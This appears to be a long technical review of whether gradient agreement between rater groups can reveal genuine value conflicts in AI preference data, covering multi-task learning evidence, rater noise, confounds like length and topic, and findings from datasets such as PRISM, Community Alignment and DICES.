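Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at other tasks. Researchers can measure this damage after training, so safety training offers a clearer test. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the damage for each attention head, a small unit that combines information from different parts of a text.

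For each head, they computed one gradient from 500 harmful prompts and another from 500 questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. They also measured how much switching the head off changed the model's knowledge and its refusals. Their conflict score multiplies how strongly the two gradients oppose each other by a measure of how much more the head matters for knowledge than for refusals. They then sorted the heads by score into four equal groups, gave each group the same safety training while freezing all other heads, and measured how much general capability the model lost per point of safety gained.

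They repeated the experiment with heads sorted by the gradients alone, which is the closer parallel to gradient agreement. Their scores convert directly to average cosines:

| Heads, by gradient cosine | Llama: cosine | Llama: cost | Qwen: cosine | Qwen: cost | Mistral: cosine | Mistral: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −0.26 | 0.34 | −0.14 | 1.19 | −0.22 | 0.55 |
| Second quarter | −0.04 | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.78 |
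| Third quarter | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Highest quarter | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

In all three models, training the heads with the best-aligned gradients did the least harm. Among the other heads, alignment did not reliably track harm. The quarter of heads where training did the most harm had a slightly positive cosine in Qwen and a cosine of almost zero in Mistral.

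The correlation between gradient opposition and overall damage was 0.96 in Llama, 0.62 in Qwen and 0.77 in Mistral. For damage to MMLU alone, it ranged from −0.13 to 0.67. Correlations for the combined score varied less, from 0.73 to 1.00. But each correlation is based on only four points, so it would have to reach about 0.95 to be statistically significant.

The forecast also depended on the calibration questions. When Cai and colleagues replaced MMLU with 100 school mathematics problems, training the quarter of heads with the lowest conflict score no longer reduced accuracy the least. In Llama, training that quarter left accuracy on such problems at 63%, while training the next quarter left it at 83%. The researchers attribute this to switching off one head at a time, because a model can often compensate for a single missing head. Agreement between rater groups may also vary by topic, which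 is a reason to measure it on the kinds of comparison that matter to the developer.

### Evidence that gradient conflict predicts harm poorly

Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks. Negative transfer occurs when this makes a task's results worse than training on that task alone, and many researchers have blamed it on gradient conflict. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on image recognition in *ForkMerge*. The target task was to recognise either paintings or quick sketches, and the other task combined all the remaining kinds of image. Starting from the same half-trained model each time, the team took a single training step on both tasks together and compared the cosine between the two tasks' gradients with the change in performance on held-out target images.

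Gradient conflict and harm to the target task were not strongly correlated, and some of the largest drops in target-task performance occurred when the gradients agreed closely. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a conflicting gradient can stop the model from overfitting the target data. To check this, they replaced the second task with weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps parameters small, and saw a similar pattern. Harm tended to appear when adding the second task made the training data less like the target's test data.

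In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) split a dataset of small photographs into 20 tasks, such as telling five kinds of fish apart, and trained three target tasks alongside random selections of the others. Throughout training, they measured the cosine similarity between the target task's gradient and the joint gradient. Low similarity was associated with several signs of worse optimisation, but it had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. The fish task did best with the selection that gave it the lowest similarity.

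Two things could help explain that last result. First, a low similarity may partly reflect a large number of tasks. The selections contained 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks, and the joint gradient includes the target task's own gradient. If all the tasks had perpendicular gradients of equal length, the cosine between the target's gradient and the joint gradient would be 0.71 with two tasks and 0.22 with twenty. Second, the additional photographs could have helped the fish task even if their gradients conflicted with its own.

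*Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (Mueller, Andrews and Dredze, 2022), an earlier study of language tasks, compared models that have a separate output layer for each task with models that share all parameters. The design changed the amount of gradient conflict but had little effect on transfer. With both designs, joint training lowered the average score by about two points on one benchmark and raised it by four to six on the other.

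Later work has mostly made the answer less clear. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) found that learning to predict electrical resistivity made predictions of hardness worse, although the two gradients had an average cosine of −0.0002. The paper calls this slight conflict, but it is indistinguishable from zero. The amount of data mattered more. The model explained 87% of the variation in hardness with 5,000 resistivity samples, but only 76% with 25,000. Because a cosine ignores how much data each task or group supplies, it can miss this kind of harm when one rater group is much larger than another.

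*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) removed the conflicting part of the gradients across a whole model while training it on mathematics, chat and instruction following. The average score fell from 44.6 to 43.0, mainly because chat got worse. This suggests that the conflict was not the main source of harm.

*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports the most favourable result. When tasks shared enough training examples (about 30% overlap, by the paper's estimate), gradient similarity had a correlation of 0.71 with the benefit of training them together. In the label-swapping experiments, gradients revealed which clients used the same labels even though the clients held different images, because all the images were of similar kinds. The task-affinity paper therefore goes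 too far in arguing that gradient conflicts reveal how tasks are related only if the tasks share examples. Its warning does apply to rater groups that saw different topics. PRISM, which has no shared items, falls far below the 30% threshold.

### Why a negative cosine need not mean harm

A negative cosine between gradients describes one small step from the model's current parameters, but harm from joint training depends on where the whole run ends. Even in a model with only two parameters, the sign of the cosine can fail to predict whether joint training does harm.

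Suppose group A rates answers about headaches and wants the direct answer to score 1 higher than the cautious one. Group B rates answers about drug doses and wants the cautious answer to score 1 higher. One parameter, $\theta_1$, makes the model more direct on every topic, while $\theta_2$ makes it more cautious about doses only. With a squared error in place of the usual loss, the two losses are

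$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 - 1)^2, \qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_2 - \theta_1 - 1)^2.$$

If both parameters start at zero, the gradients are $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$, with a cosine of −0.71. The first step for A increases B's loss, but joint training ends at $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 2$, where both losses are zero. Without $\theta_2$, no setting would satisfy both groups. The starting gradients conflict in either case, and whether the conflict lasts depends on the model's capacity.

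Larger models usually have more capacity to represent different things separately. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) occasionally inserted examples of a rare task into ordinary language training. In the first feed-forward layer of a model with 20 million parameters, the gradient from unrelated text had an average cosine of 0.10 with the rare task's gradient. With a billion parameters, the average cosine was close to zero, and the larger models also retained more of the task. Measuring agreement on a small, cheap model may therefore give the wrong answer for the model a developer intends to train.

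The training method also matters. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) derives, under simplifying assumptions, that the gradients of different tasks keep a positive cosine when a model learns to imitate example answers, because the gradients share a direction. In reinforcement learning, which compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, this shared direction cancels out and the cosine can be close to zero. Yet the paper associates imitation, the method with the higher cosine, with more conflict between tasks.

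The gap between training and generalisation best explains the ForkMerge result. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of a single step, so the length of the run can't be why the cosine failed. The more likely reason is that they judged the step on new images, where fitting the training set less closely can help. Computing one group's gradient from comparisons the model hasn't trained on should partly fix this problem.

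In multi-task learning, a prompt or a separate output layer identifies the task for the model, but a pooled reward model has no information about who made a choice. If groups A and B judge the same medical answers and pick the direct one 80% and 20% of the time, the best separate models would each have a loss of 0.50, while the best pooled model would have a loss of 0.69 for both groups. Adding capacity can't close this gap. The evidence from multi-task learning is therefore a stronger argument against relying on gradient cosines when the groups rated different items than when they rated the same ones.

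### The missing experiment

A direct test would need real raters who all judge the same few hundred pairs. The pairs should cover topics likely to divide people, such as medical caution or politics, and topics on which they probably agree. Raters should be able to accept both responses, so that a forced choice can't create a disagreement.

Researchers would have to establish the conflicts without using gradients. They could ask raters to judge some of the pairs again a week or more later. Some people who change their answers have no real opinion, but Ghafouri and colleagues also describe two other explanations. The rater may have misread the content if the ratings make no sense for it. For example, one participant scored a response that merely echoed the prompt 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. But if a rater's score for whether an AI should agree with a political statement changes by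 22 points, the rater may care about the question and still be undecided.

Repetition can't show that two groups understood the question in the same way, so the researchers would also need interviews. An interviewer could ask raters to explain a choice, clarify the instructions, present the other group's reasons and let them choose again. If the groups still differed after these steps, the difference would count as a value conflict. The study would also need pairs of groups with no value conflict, such as random halves of the same population and groups that received differently worded instructions. A measure that gave all of these pairs a negative cosine would be useless for finding value conflicts.

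Simple label-based methods should be the baseline for gradient agreement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree on shared items, after correcting for chance. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses entropy, which measures how evenly choices are split, to calculate how much of the disagreement on an item is explained by annotators' groups. In the medical example, knowing the group would remove 28% of the entropy.

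Both methods need shared items, so a fair test should vary the overlap. Researchers could collect every rater's judgment on every pair, then hide some judgments so that the groups appear to share all, 30% or none of their items. The hidden judgments would still be available to check the results. With full overlap, comparing the labels directly should be enough. With none, the natural alternative to gradient agreement is to train a separate reward model for each group and check whether the two give similar scores to the same new pairs. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) used a version of this as a baseline for clustering 30 people with 50 judgments each, and warns that models fitted to individuals become unreliable when data are scarce. Models fitted to whole groups would have more data.

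The experiment would need many conflicts as well as many comparisons. With 20 confirmed conflicts and 20 cases without one, all independent, a measured AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.07. That is precise enough to show that gradient agreement beats guessing, but detecting a small advantage over separate reward models would require a larger study. If gradient agreement has no advantage over those models even when the groups share few items, developers would have little reason to use it to detect conflicts.

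## What besides conflicting values makes gradients disagree?

Two rater groups can have opposed gradients because one group guesses, or because the groups rate different questions or fill in different forms. The cosine between their gradients can be the same in these cases as in a value conflict, so analysts need other tests to tell them apart. Gradient comparison also misses some value conflicts, because groups that want different things can have similar gradients.

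### Carelessness and reversal

Suppose group A picks the direct answer 90% of the time, while group B is in a hurry and picks at random. With equal numbers of choices, the pooled model predicts 70%. A's residual is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and B's is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the gradients have a cosine of −1. If B instead prefers the cautious answer and picks the direct one only 10% of the time, the pooled prediction is 50%, the residuals are −0.4 and 0.4, and the cosine is again −1. The gradients are longer in the second case, but length doesn't reliably distinguish guessing from opposite preferences. If A picked the direct answer 70% of the time and B 30%, the residuals would be −0.2 and 0.2, the same as when B guesses.

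Even without guessing, B can produce a gradient opposed to A's if it shares A's preferences but is less decisive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a labeler who responds to score differences as though they were half as large will judge a pair correctly 75% of the time instead of 90%. If A is right 90% of the time and B 75%, the pooled prediction is 82.5%, which lies between the two groups' rates, so their gradients point in opposite directions.

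A scale factor for each group separates these cases. All groups share one score function $r$, and group $k$'s factor $\alpha_k$ multiplies the score difference:

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big).$$

With A's factor fixed at 1, B's is 0.5 if B is half as decisive, 0 if B guesses and −1 if B wants the opposite. Predicting new choices gives a second test:

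| | B is less decisive | B guesses | B wants the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| B picks the direct answer | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Pooled prediction | 82.5% | 70% | 50% |
| Cosine at the pooled optimum | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B's scale factor | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Accuracy of a model trained on A, on B's new choices | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy of a model trained on B, on B's new choices | 75% | 50% | 90% |

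In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn such factors for several experts at once, together with a shared reward function. They tested the method on simulated experts of known types, each of whom judged 256 pairs that no other expert saw. With three reliable experts and one who guessed, the reliable experts' factors averaged about 0.88 and the guesser's was about 0. When the fourth expert instead had reversed preferences, the reliable experts' factors averaged about 0.84 and the fourth expert's averaged about −0.84.

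The data alone can't determine which side is right, because flipping the signs of the reward function and every factor leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The method follows the majority and treats reversed experts as "adversarial". Choosing the majority's side doesn't affect whether a conflict is detected, since opposite signs stay opposite. It does affect training, because a model that "corrects" a minority with different values learns the reverse of what the minority asked for.

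A single factor can also make a partial conflict look like guessing. When the fourth expert reversed its choices only some of the time, its factor came out near zero or slightly positive. A group that agrees with A about recipes and disagrees about medicine could get the same result. To tell partial conflict from guessing, an analyst can train a reward model on some of B's raters and test it on others. The model can beat 50% accuracy only if B has consistent views on each topic.

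Planting a few obvious pairs is an easier way to check for carelessness. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) models a careless rater as following the Bradley–Terry model with probability $q$ and otherwise choosing at random. With $q = 0.5$, the rater picks the better response at most 75% of the time, however obvious the choice. A group with unusual values should still reject a garbled answer nearly every time.

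Records of how people read are weaker evidence. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. But annotators may go back and forth because the choice is hard rather than because they are careless.

### Different items

The 30% overlap threshold for interpreting gradients, proposed in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, comes from predictions of molecular properties, such as different kinds of toxicity. The study compared the gradient cosine for each pair of properties with the correlation between the measured properties themselves. It then reduced the share of molecules with measurements of both:

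| Molecules with both measurements | Correlation between gradient cosines and the properties' own correlations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.15 |

The paper describes the relationship as weak below 30% overlap and strong above 40%. It recommends an overlap of at least 40%, although the correlation at 40% was only 0.53. It is also unclear which data the table describes. According to the text, the experiment used 27 types of drug side effect, which would give 351 pairs, but the results cover 66 pairs, the number that 12 properties would give.

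The paper's stronger claim is that gradients from separate samples carry no information about how tasks are related. Its proof sketch relies on such gradients being independent once the model's parameters are fixed. Their sampling errors are independent, but each gradient also estimates an average, and the averages can be related. For example, one survey can measure how support for a tax changes with age, and a survey of different people can do the same for a benefit. Comparing the two trends shows whether they run in the same direction, even though nobody answered both questions. Similarly, if two rater groups judge separate random samples from one pool of items, the expected dot product of their gradients is $\mu_A \cdot \mu_B$, the dot product of their true gradients.

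Hosseini and colleagues' simulation is a counterexample, as are Sattler and colleagues' label-swapping experiments. The experts in the simulation shared no pairs, but the signs were still correct.

Some of the decline in the table comes from the study's reference measure. The researchers computed each pair's correlation only from molecules with both measurements, so the reference became noisier as overlap fell. At 10% overlap, 14 of the 66 pairs had too few shared molecules to include. The researchers attribute half of the decline to this instability. They created the low overlap artificially, so they could have used the correlations from the complete data as the reference throughout.

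Shared items help partly because, on each shared pair, matching choices raise the dot product of the gradients and opposite choices lower it. With high overlap, the cosine is therefore partly a weighted count of matching labels.

For preference data, how raters get their items probably matters more than any fixed threshold. If raters get random items from one pool, the groups' gradients are comparable, given enough comparisons. If raters start their own conversations, as in PRISM, a difference in gradients may come from what they talked about. The molecular study gives little guidance here because it reduced overlap by random partitioning, and the paper warns that naturally different samples may behave differently.

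### Topic, language and context

The analyst can check whether topics explain a low cosine by comparing a group with itself. Suppose group A rated mostly questions about headaches and group B mostly questions about drug doses. The analyst computes the cosine between A's gradient on the headache questions and its gradient on the few dose questions it rated. If this cosine is as low as the one between A and B, the difference in topics could explain the whole result. The analyst can also give the two topics equal weight in both groups, provided each group rated some questions on each topic.

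Language can also make gradients disagree. *GradSim* (2023) uses gradient cosines to decide which languages to train together, and *Gradient Vaccine* (2020) found that related languages had more similar gradients in machine translation. The similarity to Western European languages fell gradually from West Slavic to South Slavic to East Slavic. French raters' gradients might therefore be closer to those of Polish raters than to those of Russian raters, even if all three groups wanted the same thing. If bilingual raters judge the same items in both languages, the cosine between their gradients in the two languages gives a baseline for the effect of language alone.

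The text surrounding a response can change the sign of the cosine between two gradients. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tried to trace a behaviour learned in reinforcement learning to the training responses that caused it, by comparing their gradients with a target gradient for the behaviour. Alignment was positive in every run when the target was computed in the responses' original context, but near zero or negative when it was computed in an artificial one. If group A's data include the full conversation and group B's only the last message, the analyst should trim both to the same form before comparing gradients.

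### A model too small for both groups

If the groups rated different items, their gradients may conflict because the model lacks the capacity to learn both sets of preferences. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) found that language similarity had only a limited effect on how much languages interfered with each other in training. Model size relative to the amount of data mattered more. A model trained on 15.2 million examples of one language pair showed about the same pattern of interference as a model a quarter of its size trained on 3.8 million. When translating into English, only the smallest model showed interference.

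If the opposition disappears when the measurement is repeated on a larger model, limited capacity was probably part of the cause. But extra capacity can also hide a real disagreement. The result is easier to interpret if both groups have rated some of the same items, because even a larger model can't fit opposite choices on those items.

### Length and style

Kim and colleagues also changed only the answer format of a set of questions, from true-or-false to multiple choice. The corrected cosine between the two versions was close to zero, whereas different questions with the same answer format had cosines near 0.4. This held for models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters and from early pretraining onwards.

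These gradients came from examples with a single correct answer. In a preference comparison, the effect of a format that both responses share should largely cancel out, so format is a problem mainly when the two responses have different formats.

Answer length is the most likely cause, since Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about verbosity more than anything else. Suppose neither group cares whether an answer is direct or cautious. Group A picks the shorter answer 80% of the time, group B picks the longer one 80% of the time, and the cautious answer is the longer one in 90% of pairs. Group A then picks the direct answer 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time and group B only 26%. A developer who concluded that B wants more medical caution would be wrong, because the groups differ only over length.

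If the cautious answer is longer in only half of the pairs, both groups pick the direct answer 50% of the time, and the apparent conflict over caution disappears. When it is too late to collect balanced pairs, the analyst can give each group $g$ its own preference for length, $b_g$:

$$P_g(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + b_g\,[\text{len}(y_1) - \text{len}(y_2)]\big).$$

The gradients of $r$ then reflect what length can't explain. This works only if some cautious answers are shorter than the direct ones, because otherwise the model can't separate length from caution.

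Response length also affects how much each comparison contributes to a group's average gradient. DPO's score sums log-probabilities over all the words in a response, so long responses tend to produce larger gradients and can dominate the average. Kim and colleagues cite evidence of a related effect in LESS, a method that selects training data by gradient similarity. To see how much length matters, the analyst can divide each response's score by its word count and recompute the cosine.

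### The rating form

The same response can win under one form of feedback and lose under another. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), annotators scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of them. The scores and the direct choices gave different results in about 60% of 500 comparisons, including cases where one produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners in 14% of comparisons, or about a third of those where both produced a winner. Ordinary inconsistency probably explains some of this, since a fourth annotator's direct choices matched those of three others only about 63% of the time, with ties counted as half a match.

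People also use rating scales differently. *PEBS* (2026) notes that some annotators bunch their scores on a 0–100 scale, others spread them out, and some start from a higher baseline. Subtracting one of a person's scores from another removes the baseline but not the difference in spread. If an analyst counts only gaps of at least 10 points as preferences, people who bunch their scores will seem to have fewer preferences.

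Gradients may also disagree because the groups judged responses in different media. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) studies how preferences differ between text and audio, and suggests that people may apply different criteria when listening, which takes more mental effort than reading. The best protection is to randomly assign the raters within each group to a medium. If that is no longer possible, the analyst should compare only raters who used the same medium.

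### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how common unstable answers are. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. For the typical PRISM annotator, the rate was 56%. Both rates can be right only if annotators with many such pairs were much more consistent than those with few, so the typical rate may be based on very few ratings per person. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the overall rate was 36% of 673 cases, but the prompts only had to be similar in meaning, and some differed in how harmful they were.

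Wording can have a large effect on ratings. Some PluriHarms prompts made the same request in different words, and 17% of ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a reworded version. If group A saw one wording and group B the other, their gradients might conflict even if both groups would have reacted the same way to the same text.

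Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and did well on clear items, which they offer as evidence against the simpler explanation of inattention. They also found that age, politics and other traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. Demographic groups are therefore unlikely to differ much in consistency, which is reassuring for comparisons between them.

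Inconsistency is more likely to distort comparisons between groups that are formed from annotators' ratings. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the other half, so a "permissive" group might contain many people with unstable opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased in one direction. The difference may partly be an effect of the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

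Repeating comparisons is the most direct test of how noisy raters' choices are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when participants had called a response only slightly better, they chose it again three days later in 17 of 29 cases (59%), compared with 34 of the other 46 cases (74%). If a rater picks a favoured response with probability $p$ each time, two independent choices match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The study's overall match rate of 68% corresponds to $p = 0.8$. A group with identical preferences and this much inconsistency would therefore split 80 to 20 on every pair. Limiting the analysis to strong preferences removes some of this noise, but it also removes people whose views are mild but stable.

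Repetition can't reveal whether groups read the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a statistical alternative to interviews for this, called differential item functioning analysis. It identifies questions that two groups answer differently even when their members are alike on the quality being measured. But it would also flag a real value conflict limited to a few questions. Xu and Jurgens point out that the causes can interact, since ambiguous language may lead groups to interpret the same text differently.

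### Real conflicts that gradients miss

A conflict that affects few comparisons can disappear in the average. Suppose two groups disagree only about end-of-life care, which comes up in 2% of comparisons. On those, their residuals are −0.4 and 0.4. On the other 98%, the model still has a residual of 0.05 for both groups. If every $h$ has length 1, points the same way within each kind of comparison and is perpendicular between them, the shared error has length 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 and the disagreement has length 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. The cosine is then

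$$\frac{0.049^2 - 0.008^2}{0.049^2 + 0.008^2} \approx 0.95,$$

although on questions about end-of-life care alone it is −1. Computing the cosine separately for each topic would reveal the conflict, but with 5,000 comparisons per group, only 100 would be about end-of-life care, so the estimate would be much noisier.

Disagreements can also cancel within a group, so an evenly divided group B looks as if its raters were guessing. Giving raters the same comparisons again can distinguish these cases, because raters with firm preferences would nearly always repeat their choice, while guessers would do so only half the time.

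If there are no repeats, the analyst can split each rater's comparisons into two halves and compute a gradient for each half. If a rater's two gradients are much more similar to each other than to those of other group members, the group contains people with stable but different preferences. These may still be preferences about style, such as a dislike of bullet points, so it helps to check which comparisons drive the similarity. If even two gradients from the same rater aren't similar, the raters may be guessing or there may be too little data.

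Gradients can't reveal a conflict over a feature the model doesn't represent. If two responses differ only in that feature, the model scores them almost identically however its parameters change, so $h$ is close to zero and neither group's choices produce much of a gradient. Small models are especially likely to lack features that matter only to a minority. *Why Larger Models Learn More* proves, in a simplified setting, that a network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the highest utility, defined as a task's frequency times the feature's importance to that task. The network can therefore leave out a rare feature even with unlimited training data.

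A model may also represent a feature but give it too little weight. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that similar texts are close together. For each of a set of real opinion statements, they generated one version that kept most of the words but reversed the opinion, and another that expressed the same opinion in different words. Four models placed the version with the same opinion closer to the original only 6% to 48% of the time.

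At least one of these models contained information about opinions. Blair and colleagues left its vectors unchanged and used people's votes to learn which 20 directions in them mattered for each topic, which raised accuracy from 48% to 81%. A reward model learns from preferences, so it may give opinions more weight than a general embedding model does. But each product $h_i \cdot h_j$ still depends on how the model represents the texts, and shared wording could outweigh an opposite stance.

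Analysts can adapt the artificial-conflict check to a particular disagreement. For religion, they would reverse one random group's choices only on pairs that differ in religious content. If the cosine on those pairs barely changes, they should instead compare the real groups' labels on shared items, because that comparison doesn't depend on what the model represents.

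## Which annotator groups actually disagree in existing datasets?

Groups of people differ most clearly in their political opinions and in how they rate safety and offensiveness. When people choose between chatbot responses, researchers have found small differences between individuals, and the best documented is whether they prefer paragraphs or lists. A large conflict between groups therefore looks unlikely in the main preference datasets, but the tests so far could have missed a conflict limited to a few topics.

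### Datasets that record who rated what

An analyst can compare groups only if the dataset records which person made each judgment. PRISM, Community Alignment and DICES all do this, but they contain different kinds of judgment:

| Dataset | Who rated | What they judged | Judgments per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people in 75 countries | Chatbot responses, on a hidden 1–100 scale | About 46 ratings on average |
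| Community Alignment | People in five countries | Which of several chatbot responses is best | A median of 225 pairs in a sample of 200 active raters |
| DICES-350 | 123 people in the United States | Whether a chatbot conversation is safe | 350 conversations |
| DICES-990 | At least 160 people | Whether a chatbot conversation is safe | About 400 conversations |

According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so no two people rated the same item. They scored responses from up to four language models and continued the conversation with their favourite. The British and American samples matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the dataset as a whole skews towards White, Western and English-speaking people.

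Community Alignment comes from a study with 15,000 participants. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators for Community Alignment and PRISM got the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. Comparing labels directly requires conversations that more than one person rated, so the number of these in Community Alignment is worth checking first.

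The two datasets also differ in where the responses came from. PRISM used responses from 21 language models, and Movva and colleagues found that these responses differ mostly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment used a single model, prompted to give four answers with "diverse values", so its responses differ more in content, such as luxury versus budget travel tips. A conflict over environmental values could therefore show up in Community Alignment but be almost undetectable in PRISM, even if the same people rated both.

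DICES is the best of the three for comparing labels because all 123 raters judged every conversation in DICES-350, and about 73 judged each one in DICES-990. But they rated conversations for safety, so their labels don't show which response they would have considered better.

### Do individual preferences help to predict choices?

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether a reward model predicts people's choices better when it can learn something about each person. They gave person $u$ the score function

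$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top}\, V\,(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

$e(x,y)$ is the list of 4,096 numbers a frozen reward model uses to represent a prompt and response. The columns of $V$, usually eight, are directions that everyone shares. The weights $\bar w$ describe what the population likes, and $\delta_u$ describes how person $u$ differs from it. Weights can be negative, so one person can reward what another penalises. After fitting the model, the researchers set every $\delta_u$ to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted held-out choices.

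On Community Alignment, the shared direction raised accuracy from 64% for the original reward model to 67%, so the model had learned something. The personal terms changed accuracy by −0.0007 (standard deviation 0.0019). On both datasets, a direction fitted to someone else predicted a person's choices about as well as their own did.

The result on Community Alignment was the same when we removed the penalty that keeps the personal terms small, and when we restricted the analysis to the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each. For 60 people excluded from training, personal terms fitted to five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points compared with the shared direction alone. With 50 pairs, accuracy was still 0.5 points lower.

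A null result could also mean that the method can't find individual preferences. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues invented 60 users who all judged the same pool of responses. The users liked and disliked different features of a response, such as confidence or formatting. For 37% of the distinct pairs, two users made opposite choices. In this test, a user's own direction was more accurate than another user's by 0.40, averaged over four runs.

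They also planted a preference in PRISM itself by dividing the users into two groups and altering the response representations so that one group always favoured a chosen direction and the other its opposite. With 15 pairs per user, test accuracy rose from 0.54 without the planted signal to 0.83 with it. Accuracy with a single direction for everyone stayed at 0.57.

Some earlier evidence for personalisation came from a formatting error. Eldagla and colleagues built on a method called LoRe, whose released code stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response by its punctuation. Correcting the error lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

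### What the null result rules out

The planted PRISM groups are similar to those gradient agreement is supposed to detect, so the null result is evidence about groups even though the model fitted individuals. If half of PRISM's participants had wanted the opposite of what the other half wanted in most comparisons, and the reward model represented the relevant feature, the personal terms should have helped.

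It is much weaker evidence against smaller conflicts. The weakest signal that Eldagla and colleagues planted was half as long as the typical difference between two responses. If those differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, their component along a random direction would typically be only 1/64 of their length, so the planted signal would be about 32 times as large. The signal also had no label noise, since every pair in a group pointed the same way. The smallest conflict the method can detect is therefore unknown.

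Like an average gradient, a model of individuals can easily miss a conflict over a rare topic. Suppose again that 2% of comparisons are about end-of-life care, and that half of people pick the more permissive answer 80% of the time while the other half pick it 20% of the time. Knowing each person's side would raise accuracy on those comparisons from 50% to 80%, but overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. The model also couldn't learn each person's side, because someone with 225 pairs would have about 135 for training, and fewer than three of those would be about end-of-life care.

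An analyst who already knew which side each person was on could pool 100 people from each side and have about 270 training comparisons per side on that topic. Comparing groups can therefore reveal conflicts that models of individuals miss, if the groups match the actual sides.

Letting people write their own prompts may also hide some differences. As Kirk and colleagues point out, a pooled model can learn different preferences for different kinds of question. If religious participants mostly ask about prayer and secular ones about evolution, personal terms may add little to the model even if the groups disagree.

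Eldagla and colleagues also found that two directions can have a low cosine and still give similar scores. They randomly split 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The two directions had a cosine of 0.37, but their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and each half's direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as its own. The directions fitted to PRISM and to Community Alignment had a cosine of 0.03, but their scores had a correlation of 0.61.

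These are fitted directions rather than gradients, but the same caution applies to both. Directions can differ greatly with little effect on predictions, because responses vary little along many of the 4,096 dimensions. Without the cosine between random halves for comparison, a cosine of 0.37 between conservatives and liberals could be mistaken for substantial disagreement.

### Small differences between individuals

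Movva and colleagues found a stable difference between individuals in Community Alignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between responses. This kind of network breaks complicated data into a small number of recognisable features, which a language model then described in words. They estimated how strongly each feature predicted choices and how much its effect varied between annotators.

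The most divisive feature was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Its effect varied about twice as much between annotators as that of the next most divisive feature. Most annotators preferred lists, and writing in paragraphs lowered a response's predicted win rate by 48 points, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Learning each active annotator's preference between the two, from up to 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC for predicting their other choices by up to 1.1%.

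This gain is compatible with the null result on the same dataset. Movva and colleagues first found a feature that divides people and then estimated one number per annotator, which takes little data. Eldagla and colleagues' model also had to learn the directions themselves. Part of the gain may also come from a difference between more and less active annotators, because the baseline model was trained on the less active half and tested on the more active half. Adjusting it to any active annotator could therefore have helped. Testing each person with someone else's preference for lists, as Eldagla and colleagues did with their directions, would show how much of the gain is specific to each person.

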